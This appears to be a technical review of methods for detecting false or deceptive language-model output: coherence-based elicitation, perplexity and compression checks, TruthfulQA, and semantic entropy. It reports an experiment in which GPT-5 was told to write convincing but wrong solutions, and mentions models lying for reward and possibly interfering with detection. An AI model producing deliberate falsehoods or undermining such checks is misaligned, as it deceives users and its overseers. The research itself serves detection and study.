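Mutual predictability differs slightly from a code length because it measures how well each label can be predicted from all the others, whereas someone decoding a message has only the earlier labels. This difference matters when false answers are consistent with one another. In the thousand-question example, an ideal predictor that knows 999 answers can predict the last one almost perfectly, whether they follow the true 500-bit rule or the 520-bit rule that moves every answer down one place, so the number of bits needed to state the rule hardly affects the score.

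The measure that Qiu and colleagues propose includes this cost. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

where the probabilities come from a model that has seen the earlier answers, either in its prompt or in training. With the sign reversed, this is the prequential code length of the whole set, so the most coherent answers are the ones that compress best.

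In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Of the rest, half have mustard on burgers and, independently, half have ketchup on fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are therefore each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35%. But only 17.5% of people have both, so that pair of answers takes 2.5 bits to encode, while mayonnaise on both takes 1.7. Looking for coherence can therefore favor answers that are not the most likely individually. This is useful if a likely individual answer is a misconception that clashes with everything else the model has learned, and harmful if the answer that clashes is true.

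Theorem 5.5 is their result, described earlier, about which prior is best for penalizing long descriptions. Leaving out a small correction, it guarantees with probability 1 − δ that a learner with N correct answers has an accuracy on all questions of at least

A − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N) − L · √(2 / (N log₂(1/δ))).

Here A is the average accuracy of answer sets drawn from some comparison distribution, and L is the average number of bits needed to encode them under the prior. (One part of L has opposite signs in the published formula and the proof, but this doesn't affect which prior is best.) If the comparison distribution is the one that generated the correct answers, L is smallest when the prior matches it, because a code built for the wrong distribution needs more bits on average.

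The proof assumes that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than L, which makes the guarantee weak. Suppose L is 500 bits and log₂(1/δ) is 5,000. With 10,000 correct answers, the second term is 1, so the guaranteed accuracy is below zero. With a million correct answers, the guarantee is A − 0.11, and the prior affects only 0.01 of that loss. Qiu and colleagues stress that the method with the best worst-case guarantee may not be the best in practice, and they haven't compared it with other penalties.

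The theorem also doesn't cover a search that is given no correct answers, such as ICM. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that a pretrained model already incorporates the correct answers in its training text, so maximizing coherence alone has nearly the same effect. They offer a heuristic argument but no proof. However, the training text also contains popular mistakes.

They consider the objection that the search might settle on a conspiracy theory, and reply that most such theories contradict much of the training text and so have long descriptions from the start. Their condition for success is that the truth must be more coherent than the average set of answers drawn from the prior. This seems too weak for a search without labels, because that search looks for the most coherent set of all, so the truth has to be more coherent than every other set.

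### Coherence compared with a model judge

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether coherence can reveal deliberately wrong answers. They gave GPT-5 groups of about five related problems from HARDMath, a collection of difficult applied mathematics problems. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions for some groups and, as instructed, incorrect but convincing ones for others. A much weaker model with 0.6 billion parameters then scored the solutions in two ways.

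The first score, which served as the model judge, was the sum of the log-probabilities that the weak model assigned to each solution separately. The deceptive solutions scored higher than the honest ones. The second score was the number of bits saved by encoding a group of solutions together instead of separately, which is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure of coherence. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure, even though the mathematics was probably too difficult for the weak model.

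This is the most direct evidence that joint compression can distinguish truth from deception where the probability of single texts fails, but it is preliminary. The method was compared with a judge that only rated how probable the text was, not one asked to look for errors. Solutions to related problems can also compress well together because they repeat phrases and notation, which has little to do with whether they are right. And a model told to be wrong five times probably makes five unrelated errors, which are the kind of falsehood that compresses worst. Qiu and colleagues claim that answers are truthful if they are plausible together across many contexts. A consistently altered gazetteer is a counterexample, unless the contexts include evidence from outside it.

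In a second experiment, they repeatedly resampled a small Llama model's answers to 100 GSM8K problems, each time using other answers as examples. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and accuracy on new problems rose from about 30% to 40%. But individual runs typically peaked around round 20, at 45.9% on average, and then declined. So the search can keep increasing coherence after accuracy starts to fall, and finding the best round requires knowing the correct answers.

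### When another concept predicts the labels better

A long search may converge on a persona. Qiu and colleagues resampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to twelve scientific and four emotional questions for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually adopted the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They chose this example because the effect was especially clear, and two other setups gave less consistent results. The experiment measured only style, but a persona with false beliefs could make a set of answers predictable in the same way.

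*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when truth competes with other concepts. In place of ICM, it uses a method that feeds predictions back as examples and needs less compute, along with CCS and other probes. In one test, each GSM8K problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the competing feature was extra punctuation marks, and less than two when it was grammatical tense, presumably because these features were less salient to the models.

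A more realistic test used political statements from a fact-checking website, each labelled for whether it was true and which side it favoured. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method still produced answers that matched political leaning better than truth. The exceptions were combinations of many PCA probes.

Asking the right question may not be enough for the search to find the true answers. Suppose that, given the other labels, a model assigns probability 0.95 to the correct label for each statement's political leaning but only 0.7 to the correct label for its truth. For 1,000 statements, the leaning labels take 74 bits and the truth labels take 515. Labelling by leaning misreads the question, which should lengthen the description by a fixed amount. If that amount is 20 bits, leaning gives the shorter description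 once there are at least 46 statements, and its advantage grows with each further unlabelled statement.

The same could happen with popular beliefs, if a model can predict what people think more reliably than what is true. The TruthfulQA result is some evidence against this, since ICM mostly identified the true answers there, but the leak in the consistency rule weakens that evidence. The truth about many famous misconceptions is also well documented, so a model can learn it from people. A harder test would use questions that the model can answer more accurately than nearly everyone who wrote its training text.

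Canavan and colleagues found other weaknesses. They mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, and the methods gave both about equally confident scores. They also imitated a search for rare misconduct, using command sequences that were at least 99% safe. No method that learned from these sequences achieved an AUROC above 0.75 in distinguishing safe from malicious ones. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Adding such easy labelled examples to CCS, or combining many probes, helped in some tests but not reliably.

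The experimenters could see these failures only because they had the correct labels. People most want such a search when nobody has the correct labels, and a set of labels that tracks political leaning or a persona's opinions would then look just as coherent as a correct one. Canavan and colleagues also did not test models that deliberately interfere with the search.

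## Are false statements less probable as text?

A search for consistent labels needs many related claims, but often there is only one text to judge, such as a headline or a single reply. The simplest detectors measure how predictable its wording is, using either its perplexity under a language model or how much gzip can compress it, and label the text false if it is too unpredictable. They can work only if false statements are usually less probable as text than true ones.

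### Fact-checking by perplexity

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Lee, Bang and colleagues tested whether false claims about the disease are less probable as text (*Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, 2020). They used a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that predates the disease. For each claim, they took the three most relevant sentences they found in scientific articles or fact-checkers' source material. They then trained GPT-2 further on all of these sentences, without showing it the claims or any labels, and measured each claim's perplexity. The statement that COVID-19 spreads mainly through respiratory droplets had a perplexity of 5.8, and "5G helps COVID-19 spread" had a perplexity of 178.2.

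With a threshold chosen on some of the claims and tested on the rest, the method correctly classified 75.4% of 142 scientific claims and 74.4% of 340 mostly political ones. Always answering "false" would have done worse on the first set (71.1%) but better on the second (77.4%), because most of the claims were false. Unlike that constant answer, the method did recognize some true claims.

A year later, Lee, Bang and colleagues dropped the extra training in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (2021). They put the evidence in the prompt, followed by the claim, and computed perplexity over the claim's tokens only. A claim counted as supported if the evidence backed it and as unsupported otherwise. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters), with the perplexity threshold set using 50 labelled claims.

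| Claims | Always giving the commoner label | Perplexity with evidence | Perplexity without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts and myths about COVID-19 | 58.7% | 78.2% | 73.4% |
| Social and political claims about COVID-19 | 77.4% | 72.8% | 72.0% |
| FEVER (altered Wikipedia sentences) | 50.0% | 73.7% | 56.7% |

FEVER is the fairest test because half its claims are supported. Without evidence, perplexity did little better than chance there, so the method mostly measured how well a claim fitted the evidence supplied with it. On the scientific claims, removing the evidence lowered the score by only five points, although GPT-2 could not have learned anything about COVID-19 in training. It must have relied on general medical knowledge or on how people word myths.

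Negation caused problems in both studies. When Lee and colleagues added a negated copy of every scientific claim, with the opposite label, the smallest GPT-2's accuracy fell from 66.8% to 53.0%. Only two labelled claims were used to set the threshold in this test. Evidence that refutes a claim also tends to repeat its words. For the false claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms, the 2020 system retrieved a sentence reporting no evidence that it does, and training on that sentence made the false claim more probable.

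Fact-checkers could still use perplexity scores to decide which claims to read first. In both COVID-19 sets, more than 80% of the claims with the highest perplexity were unsupported. In the political set, though, 77% of claims picked at random would already have been unsupported.

Some later work instead uses perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a text's wording is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rewrote true and false statements in various ways and compared their average perplexity with how often their word sequences occurred in a large body of training text. The correlation was −0.69, so more common wording tended to have lower perplexity. The model's internal signals of truth became less reliable as the wording became less familiar.

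### What else makes a sentence improbable

A sentence's surprisal comes from all its words, and most of them have nothing to do with whether it is true. Suppose a little-known chemist discovered a compound. The chemist's name in the true sentence might take 30 bits to encode, while Marie Curie's name in a false version would take far fewer. Awkward wording can also raise a true sentence's surprisal. Lee and colleagues found that a true but clumsily worded post about a company selling COVID-19 tests had an extremely high perplexity.

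The longer the text, the less a single false word raises its perplexity. A ten-token sentence with 3 bits of surprisal per token has a perplexity of 8. If one token is a false word that takes 10 bits instead of 3, the average rises to 3.7 bits and the perplexity to 13. In a hundred-token paragraph, the same false word raises the perplexity only to 8.4, a change too small to notice. Adding up the surprisals instead of averaging them avoids this dilution, but it gives long texts high scores even when they are true.

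A detector that responds to length can do very well on a badly built test. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers. The hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A simple classifier that used six surface features of the answers, including length and the number of negations, separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.973 without using the questions. Total surprisal would probably also do well on this test, because it increases with length.

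The same answer can also be written in several ways. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes how variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS" split an answer's probability. If a model gives the true answer 60%, spread evenly over four wordings, each wording gets 15%, so a false answer with a single wording and 25% looks more probable. The same mass splitting distorted Krestnikov's comparisons, but here it puts the true answer at a disadvantage.

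Comparing two versions of the same sentence removes most of these differences. GPT-2 gave "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" a perplexity of 97, which rose to 201 when "helps" replaced "prevents". But the false version gets the lower perplexity when people repeat it more often than the true one.

### Popular mistakes and TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark built to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have high likelihood on the model's training distribution. Better training makes these errors more likely, although it reduces other errors, such as getting the product of two large numbers wrong. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, while the version with 175 billion answered that you would have seven years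 of bad luck.

The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. Any answer that asserts nothing false counts as truthful, including "No comment". The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. The largest models in a family were generally the least truthful.

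In one part of the study, Lin and colleagues tested whether false statements are less probable as text. For each question, they computed the probability of every true and false reference answer and took the true answers' share of the total. No model did significantly better than random guessing, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. A detector that labeled the more probable answer as true would therefore have been useless on such questions.

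The GPT-Neo/J models also became less truthful with size. GPT-3 was used to help select the questions, but these models were not, so the trend is probably not just a result of questions that exploited GPT-3's peculiarities. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these control questions. Both results support the explanation that the models had learned popular mistakes. They don't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary use, because the questions were chosen to provoke them.

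Models have since improved a great deal. In 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version with one true and one false answer per question. Their post *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now often score highest, which reverses the earlier trend. According to Namjoo and colleagues, current models come close to the human score on the new version.

Those scores are hard to interpret because the answer choices alone often reveal which one is correct. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice test with the question hidden. On the newer version, a classifier using Namjoo and colleagues' six surface features reached 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Negation was the most useful clue, partly because "nothing happens" is often the right reply to a question about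 a superstition. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answers alone. Their cleaned version keeps 476 of the 790 pairs and reduces the classifier's AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also notes evidence of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training.

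The newer test also measures which of two answers a model chooses, rather than the probability of a text. A model can choose the true answer while still giving the superstition a higher probability on an ordinary web page, so high scores don't show that perplexity has become better at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

### Low perplexity and a wrong answer

Popular mistakes come from the training text, but a model's architecture can also make it confidently wrong. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for a task with an indisputable right answer, repeating a string of zeros and ones. They measure log-perplexity, the average surprisal of the correct digits in natural-logarithm units, or nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

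The theorem covers transformers that generate one token at a time and use "compact" position embeddings, a technical condition that most commonly used methods satisfy. Suppose such a model always outputs the most probable bit and correctly copies some endlessly growing string, assigning each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for every sufficiently large length, there is another string that the model copies wrongly, even though that string's log-perplexity is at most a tiny amount above −ln(1 − γ). If the model assigns probability 1 to every correct bit of the first string, γ is 0 and the log-perplexity of the failed strings approaches zero as their length grows.

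The proof starts with the string that the model copies correctly and flips one bit. An earlier theorem states that the model gives almost the same output probabilities for two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions. When N is large, one bit in N is a small enough fraction, so the model responds to the altered string almost as it did to the original and gets the flipped bit wrong. That bit's surprisal is high, but numerical safeguards keep it finite, and averaging divides it by N.

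Suppose a model gives probability 0.999 to each of 999 correct bits and 0.001 to one flipped bit. The flipped bit contributes 6.9 nats and the other 999 together contribute 1 nat, so the log-perplexity is 0.0079. With one flipped bit in 10,000, it is 0.0017. A perfect copy would score 0.0010 at either length, so the gap between a perfect copy and one with a single error shrinks from 0.0069 to 0.0007.

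Veličković and colleagues tested this with strings of zeros and with the same strings ending in a single 1. They used Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, and a small transformer trained only to copy. As the strings got longer, both models gave the two inputs increasingly similar output probabilities. The chance of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the log-perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results followed the same trend but were noisy, because it sometimes predicted the end of the string too early. A long row of identical digits is an extreme input, so the test illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often the problem occurs with ordinary text.

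Averaging is not the only difficulty. Veličković and colleagues also consider a model that answers yes-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ. Its log-perplexity on the correct answers is

−a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ.

The first term is the cost of its right answers and the second the cost of its mistakes, which rises steeply as γ approaches zero. The formula gives these values for four models:

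| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Someone choosing by perplexity would prefer the second model to the first, even though it makes 50% more mistakes. A model with a confidence of 0.99 would need an accuracy of 91% to match the second model's perplexity. Too little confidence also raises perplexity, so the fourth model has a lower perplexity than the third despite making twice as many mistakes.

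The ranking may hold on familiar data but fail on unfamiliar data. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and saved a version every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities.

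These results are about choosing between models when the right answers are known. A lie or error detector has the harder task of judging a single statement without them. In the copying task, the model gave a high probability to every bit it wrote, so its errors don't stand out. The high surprisal belongs to the correct bit, which the model did not write. The model with a constant confidence of 0.99 gives each of its answers that probability, right or wrong, so a detector based on it would have an AUROC of 0.5. Real models vary in their confidence, which may carry some information, and sampling several answers can show whether a model's answers are consistent. For deliberate falsehoods, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *Confidently Deceptive* found that instructions to state them shifted token-level uncertainty in different directions in different models.

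### What general compressors detect

Gzip is used in practice to catch some false output, but because that output compresses unusually well. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, transcribes audio in 30-second windows and sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), it first picks the most probable token at every step. If gzip can then shrink the text by a factor of more than 2.4, or if the average log-probability per token is below −1, Whisper transcribes the window again with more randomness.

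A looping transcript is a false record of what the speaker said, and the gzip check catches it because repetitive text compresses too well. The probability check instead catches text to which the model assigned a low probability. The paper also reports that Whisper sometimes invents a transcript unrelated to the audio. The gzip check won't flag an invented transcript that is fluent and not repetitive. The benefit of the retries is also unclear, since adding them left the average word error rate on seven datasets unchanged at 10.6%.

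Gzip and a language model can differ on which text is more predictable. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that text written by language models compresses better than human text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found the opposite in its sample, where gzip reduced human text to 54.1% of its size and machine text to 58.7%. Yet the machine text had the lower perplexity under GPT-2, 30.2 compared with 40.0. Both studies compared texts by who wrote them, so neither result shows whether a text was true.

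A few researchers have used compressors to look for human deception. Ting, Fisher and Bauer (2017), in *Compression-Based Algorithms for Deception Detection*, started with a measure of how much two texts have in common:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Here C is the compressed size of a text, and xy is the two texts joined. The distance is near 1 if the texts share nothing; if y repeats x, compressing them together takes hardly more space than compressing x alone, so the distance is near 0.

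Ting and colleagues used a compressor to compare writing samples from people who had submitted academic or business texts, then described their neighbourhood while hiding their identity, and then described their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The honest and deceptive samples formed separate clusters. To check whether the compressor was only separating the samples by topic, the researchers removed the word "neighborhood", and the clusters remained. They also added real passages by McCarthy, which clustered separately from the imitations. These controls are fairly weak, because a description of a neighbourhood differs from a business report in many other words.

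The distance measure failed on hotel reviews, where the deception was in the content. Ting and colleagues then trained a compressor called PPM, which predicts each character from the few before it, once on genuine reviews and once on fake ones. They assigned each new review to whichever version encoded it in fewer bits. This method was right 85% of the time, while standard classifiers using features such as sentence length reached at most 65%. The amount of training text also mattered. In another dataset, which had far more honest samples than deceptive ones, the method misclassified many of the deceptive samples until the researchers balanced the two sets.

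The compressor may have learned where the reviews came from. The genuine reviews came from travel websites, while the fake ones came from paid online workers who had 30 minutes to write each one. *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection* (Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson, 2022) lists such differences in origin and whether the reviewer owns the product as possible confounds.

PPM measures whether a text resembles labelled examples of deception, so even a clear result would not show that lies take more bits than the truth. A fake review can be predictable to a compressor trained on fake reviews. *PhishZip* (2020) uses the same principle to recognize fraudulent websites, with lists of words typical of them. *Adaptive context modeling for deception detection in emails* (2011) had already applied PPM to emails.

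No study appears to have tested gzip or PPM on lies told by a language model. The closest results come from Krestnikov, who found that gzip compressed correct solutions only slightly more than solutions with random errors, and from Qiu and colleagues, who used a small language model instead of a general compressor. Training PPM to recognize a model's lies would require labelled examples, and PPM might learn only the style in which that model lies.

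## How well does disagreement between sampled answers reveal hallucination?

Wording affects the probability of a single text, but if we ask a model the same question several times, we can check whether the answers agree in meaning, however they are worded. The hope is that the answers agree when the model has learned the fact and vary when it hallucinates. There is a statistical reason to expect this for facts that follow no pattern.

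### Why guesses scatter

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

Training favours guesses that are spread out like this. If a model has no information about a birthday and gives all 365 days the same probability, its cross-entropy loss on the date is about 8.5 bits. Putting half its probability on one randomly chosen date would raise the loss to 9.5 bits on average. So if the training text doesn't contain a person's birthday, minimizing cross-entropy pushes the model toward a uniform guess, and 364 of 365 sampled answers will be wrong.

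In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) estimate how often a model will be in this position. They consider only arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch and where, and not systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which follow from rules that a model can learn. They use an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing: the chance that the next item from a source has not appeared before is roughly the share of items so far that appeared exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday is missing from the text.

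A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, like a forecaster who says "30%" on days of which 30% turn out rainy. A calibrated model that generates birthday statements will therefore also talk about unseen birthdays about 20% of the time, and nearly all of those statements will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n,

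where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents the last term is 0.007. The term before it is negligible for lunches, because there are vastly more false stories about lunch than true ones. But each birthday has only 364 false alternatives, which makes the term 0.82, so the bound says nothing about the example that best illustrates it.

The 2025 paper repairs this with a different proof, which starts from the simpler problem of telling true statements from false ones. Let V be the number of plausible true statements and E the number of plausible false ones. We can turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and test it on a mixture of half true statements from the training source and half random false ones. The classifier can go wrong in two ways:

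- It can accept false statements. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, so the model produces them at least as often as a random draw from all false statements would.
- It can reject true statements. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements the same total probability as they have in the training source. The true ones among them can hold at most V/E of that total, since none has more than 1/E, and the rest must belong to false statements.

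Together these give

model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − V/E − miscalibration.

For a single unseen birthday, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects everything and is wrong half the time. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

When there are many questions of this kind, the proof gives a lower bound on the error rate that is close to the share of training examples whose question appears only once. If that share is 20% of a billion examples, a calibrated model must be wrong about birthdays at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model has an error rate barely above 20%, so the bound is nearly exact in this idealized setting.

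The theory supports looking for scattered answers, but it describes models after their first stage of training, on ordinary text. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) notes that at this stage, perfect calibration on rare facts could force a model to give probability to completions it has never seen. Later training, which aims to make the model helpful and reduce errors, made GPT-4 less well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and may also teach models to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who optimizes for them favours models that always answer. A model trained this way could settle on one wrong guess and repeat it, so its answers would no longer scatter.

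Models also make errors about facts that aren't arbitrary. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. Counting letters follows a simple rule, but the model receives the word in chunks of several letters, which makes counting hard. All ten answers were wrong, but because only two different answers appeared, their entropy is at most 1 bit, far below the 8.5 bits of an unknown birthday. Many models also invent article titles, although most real titles appear in several places online. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why models must invent titles, and suggest that limited capacity may be one cause.

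### Semantic entropy, step by step

To use scattered answers as a detector, one needs a way to count them that ignores wording. Kuhn and colleagues proposed one in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a detector of confabulations a year later. It has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, changing only the random seed, and record the probability of each. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
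2. Group the answers by meaning. An answer joins a group if it and the group's first member entail each other, meaning that each implies the other in the context of the question. If it fits no group, it starts a new one. A second language model judges entailment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the sums so that they total 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

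Each answer has to entail the other because "in Leeds" implies "in England", but not the reverse. The context matters because the word "Paris" implies nothing by itself, but as a reply to a question about the capital of France it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

If the model's provider doesn't release token probabilities, one can use the share of answers in each group instead, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy. Suppose we ask ten times for the birthplace of a little-known chemist. Four answers mean Leeds, three mean Hull, two mean York and one means Derby. The semantic entropy is

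−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 nats.

| How the ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All ten alike | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| All ten different | 2.30 |

If all ten answers mean Leeds but each is worded differently, their semantic entropy is zero. An entropy over wordings would be 2.30 nats, the same as for ten different cities.

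Ten sampled answers give only a rough estimate of entropy. The estimate cannot exceed 2.30 nats, even for a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays, whose true entropy is 5.90 nats. It can also miss a rare alternative. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all give that answer in 35% of cases, and five samples will in 59%.

Semantic entropy is also a score for the question rather than for any particular answer, so "Leeds" and "Derby" get the same score in the example. To decide whether the model was right, Farquhar and colleagues sampled a separate answer at a low temperature, which usually produces the answer the model is most likely to give.

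### The result in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and short mathematics problems. Some of these datasets normally include a passage that contains the answer, but the researchers removed the passages because the models made too few mistakes with them. They used GPT-4 to check each answer against the reference answer.

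The study compared semantic entropy with three other detectors. The first, naive entropy, does the same calculation over wordings instead of meanings. The second, reported belief, is the probability the model gives, when asked, that its own answer is true. Before being asked, the model saw its other sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples. The third is a classifier trained on the model's hidden state to predict whether the answer is correct.

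| Detector | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Reported belief | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. Reported belief improved with model size, so Farquhar and colleagues suggested it might catch up with semantic entropy in very capable honest models. The trained classifier did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

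This test counts every wrong answer as a positive, including those the method cannot be expected to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations were a large part of these models' errors, since a method that looks only for arbitrary answers did better than a classifier that could in principle learn to spot any kind of error. This inference was reasonable for models from 2023 answering without reference material, but it may not hold for newer models.

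They write that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". They exclude from its scope errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward, all of which can produce the same answer every time.

### Where the grouping goes wrong

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a false alarm. Asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The precise date implies the year but not the other way round, so the method put the answers in two groups and predicted a confabulation, although both were correct. An even split between two groups gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. Missing a real disagreement would be more dangerous. If the entailment model classified "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" as equivalent, answers split between the two would have an entropy of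 zero.

The best model for judging entailment depended on the task. For single sentences the researchers chose GPT-3.5, which agreed well with human raters. For longer texts they used DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained to recognize entailment, and relaxed the rule so that one-way entailment was enough if neither answer contradicted the other. Pesaranghader and Li describe a variant without entailment tests, which converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups answers whose numbers are close. They warn that the sampling temperature needs calibrating, because too much variety inflates the entropy and too little hides real disagreement.

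Even with perfect grouping, semantic entropy fails on questions with several right answers. If a model knows all four primes below ten and picks one at random when asked for one, its semantic entropy is 1.39 nats. That is higher than the 1.28 of the model guessing the chemist's birthplace, even though its answers are always right. Statisticians call variation inherent in the data aleatoric uncertainty, and variation due to missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate them, and *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. An entropy computed from one model's probabilities measures how widely that model spreads its answers, whatever the reason. Asking for the largest prime below ten would solve the problem here, but people often deliberately ask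 questions with several right answers.

Long answers need a different procedure, because two full biographies of the same person will rarely imply each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. A language model split the biographies into 150 factual claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, that model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Each claim was scored by the average semantic entropy over its six questions, with the original claim included among the answers. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true, although a version of reported belief did slightly better once the system had discarded the most suspicious fifth of the claims. Most of the procedure's errors came from the questions, which sometimes missed the point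 of the claim.

Checking each claim takes 18 extra answers, or 2,700 for 21 short biographies. A single question requires less computation, but sampling ten answers still takes roughly ten times as much as answering once. Grouping those answers takes up to 18 entailment checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ.

### One pass instead of ten

Measuring the entropy of the next-token probabilities takes less computation, because the model already computes these probabilities while writing a single answer. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, build a detector called the Calibrated Entropy Score from the sequence of these token entropies.

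They first collect token entropies from answers known to be correct. Let F(z) be the share of these that are no larger than z. For a new answer with average token entropy h̄ and maximum token entropy h_max, the score is

√(F(h̄) · F(h_max)).

If the new answer's average exceeds 70% of the reference values and its maximum exceeds 98%, the score is √(0.70 × 0.98) = 0.83. The maximum matters because a sentence that invents a date may be quite predictable except at the date. Averaging hides that one uncertain token, for the same reason that a single false word barely changes a paragraph's perplexity. But a high maximum can also occur where several phrasings would work equally well.

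An unsupervised version takes the reference values from all answers, right or wrong, so it needs no labels. It did about as well as the version with labels, which is plausible because the reference values only put the average and the maximum on a common scale.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question-answering benchmarks, with 500 answers for each of the 80 model-benchmark pairs, and compared the score with 16 other detectors. The unsupervised version won 66.8% of pairwise comparisons. It beat semantic entropy in 72.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Its average rank among the 17 detectors was 6.29. The best average was 6.16, so no detector was consistently near the top.

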